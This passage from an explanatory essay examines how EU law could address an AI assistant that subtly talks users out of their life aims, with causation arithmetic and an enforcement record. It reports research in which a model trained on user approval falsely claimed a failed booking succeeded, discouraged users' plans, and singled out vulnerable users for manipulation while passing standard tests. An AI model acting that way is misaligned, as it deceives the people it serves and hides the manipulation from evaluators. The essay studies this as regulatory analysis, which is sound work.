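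This method would detect almost nothing in Ana's case, because she has no regrets to express and does not ask for moral verdicts. Each evening's conversation would probably be rated "none" or "mild", where "mild" means that the assistant may subtly influence a user who still makes her own decisions. A regulator who relied on these ratings would conclude that all 240 conversations were harmless. To find the pattern, a company would have to link a user's conversations over time, which is considerably more intrusive.

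The study's evidence on the drift variant is mixed. Users rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion positively more often, so training on approval could reward distortion. But in a test with 360 artificial prompts, one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies during training neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers. That model was trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and the result applies only to it.

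### What training on approval can produce

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model directly on approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to earn good ratings. In one setting, the model tried and failed to book a trip, and users gave bad ratings if they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to make users doubt the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

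That question closely resembles a remark about night shifts. No one had given the model an opinion about New York, and it discouraged the trip only to avoid a bad rating. The experiment therefore shows that approval training can teach a model to talk people out of their plans. A regulator would need to establish this mechanism in the drift variant.

In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise them from background information and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The manipulative models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering out bad conversations during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

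A company could fairly object that these users were simulated, that the model is old and small, and that the researchers call some of the feedback unrealistic. Developers of commercial assistants also use many other training signals. The experiment proves that the mechanism is possible, but only a company's own records could show that it operated in a particular product.

### A 1-point effect among a million users

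Suppose an assistant has a million users who each start with a long-held aim, and 20% of them would drop that aim within eight months even if the assistant were balanced. Suppose the slant raises this share by 1 percentage point, the size of the covert effect on political views. This figure is only an illustration, because no study has measured the effect on life aims. The table compares it with a 21-point effect.

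| | 1-point effect | 21-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| Would have dropped the aim anyway | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Dropped it because of the slant | 10,000 | 210,000 |
| Total who dropped it | 210,000 | 410,000 |
| Chance that the slant made the difference for one of them | About 5% | About 51% |

With a 1-point effect, 10,000 people give up an aim they would otherwise have kept. A court can't easily tell them apart from the 200,000 others who used the assistant, heard about the drawbacks and would have given up regardless. If Ana is one of these 210,000 people and the court knows nothing else about her, the company can say there is a 95% chance she would have given up anyway. It can say the same about everyone else in the group, even though 10,000 of them would have kept their aim.

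The chance passes 50% only when the slant at least doubles the number of people who drop their aims. Some American courts have used a doubling of risk as a threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. Details about Ana, such as early enthusiasm followed by unusually frequent discouragement, could raise the chance in her case, but rarely from 5% to above 50%.

The calculation also assumes that the slant never helps anyone keep an aim. If it made 30,000 people give up and provoked 20,000 others into carrying on, the average effect would still be 1 point. The same average could also hide a strong effect on a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a 50-point effect on those 20,000 people and no effect on anyone else would produce the same 10,000 losses. An authority should therefore look separately at groups such as isolated or depressed users, particularly since Article 5(1)(b) protects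 some of them.

Detecting the effect at all would take a large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 21%, researchers would need more than 25,000 people in each of two groups. A company with a million users could run a trial that size, but most universities could not.

These numbers matter less for a fine than for compensation, because an authority enforcing Article 5 does not need to name the people whom the assistant changed. The harm to each of them must still be significant. That requirement might be met if the assistant led ten thousand people to abandon their careers, but it would not be met if a million people became slightly less keen on their plans.

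To claim damages herself, Ana would need proof about her own case. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes this easier in some cases. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the link is at least likely. But the directive compensates only certain losses, including medically recognised damage to mental health. It could help in the vulnerable-user variant if Ana's depression became worse, but a contented user without a diagnosis would have no claim.

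### Who can complain in Europe

Complaints go to different authorities depending on the law.

| Law | Who can complain | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission's AI Office has powers where one company develops both the general-purpose model and the assistant |
| Digital Services Act | Users and organisations acting for them | National Digital Services Coordinators; the Commission for very large services |
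| Consumer law | Consumers, consumer organisations and competitors, depending on national rules | National consumer authorities and courts |
| GDPR | People whose data the company processes, or organisations acting for them | National data-protection authorities |

The AI Act's broad rule on who can complain matters because Ana is unlikely to complain about an assistant she likes. Her sister or a consumer organisation could complain instead. However, the Act only requires the authority to take the complaint into account. Under the GDPR, someone who complains can go to court if the authority ignores the complaint for three months.

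An authority that opens a case can demand documents, technical information and, where necessary, access to software under the EU's general rules on product safety checks. The AI Act gives explicit access to training data only for high-risk systems, and an ordinary chat assistant is usually not one. The company might therefore dispute a request for the data that would best explain the assistant's slant.

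### The enforcement record

As of December 2026, no European authority appears to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b), partly because many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate their authorities. Distortion and significant harm are also hard to prove, which is probably another reason authorities would start with other laws.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has taken the best-known action against a companion chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and noted that the app could influence a user's mood. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for failing to identify a valid legal basis for processing personal data, giving users inadequate privacy information and having no effective age check. It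 also opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

The Garante's worries in 2023 were close to value-shifting conversation, but it could establish the breaches by reading the privacy notice and trying to sign up as a child, without showing that Replika had changed anyone. If Ana's company had made similar mistakes, an authority could punish it in the same way, even in the basic case.

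Consumer authorities have also preferred facts they can check directly. In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, opened an investigation into the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its answers might be false. The AGCM closed the case after DeepSeek committed to better warnings, and did not have to find a user who had been harmed by believing a false answer.

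The same approach could require Ana's company to warn users about a known slant, but only if someone had measured it first. Otherwise, an authority can correct only what it can see from outside. For example, Luka could fix all three problems the Garante found without changing what its chatbot says to an adult about her plans.
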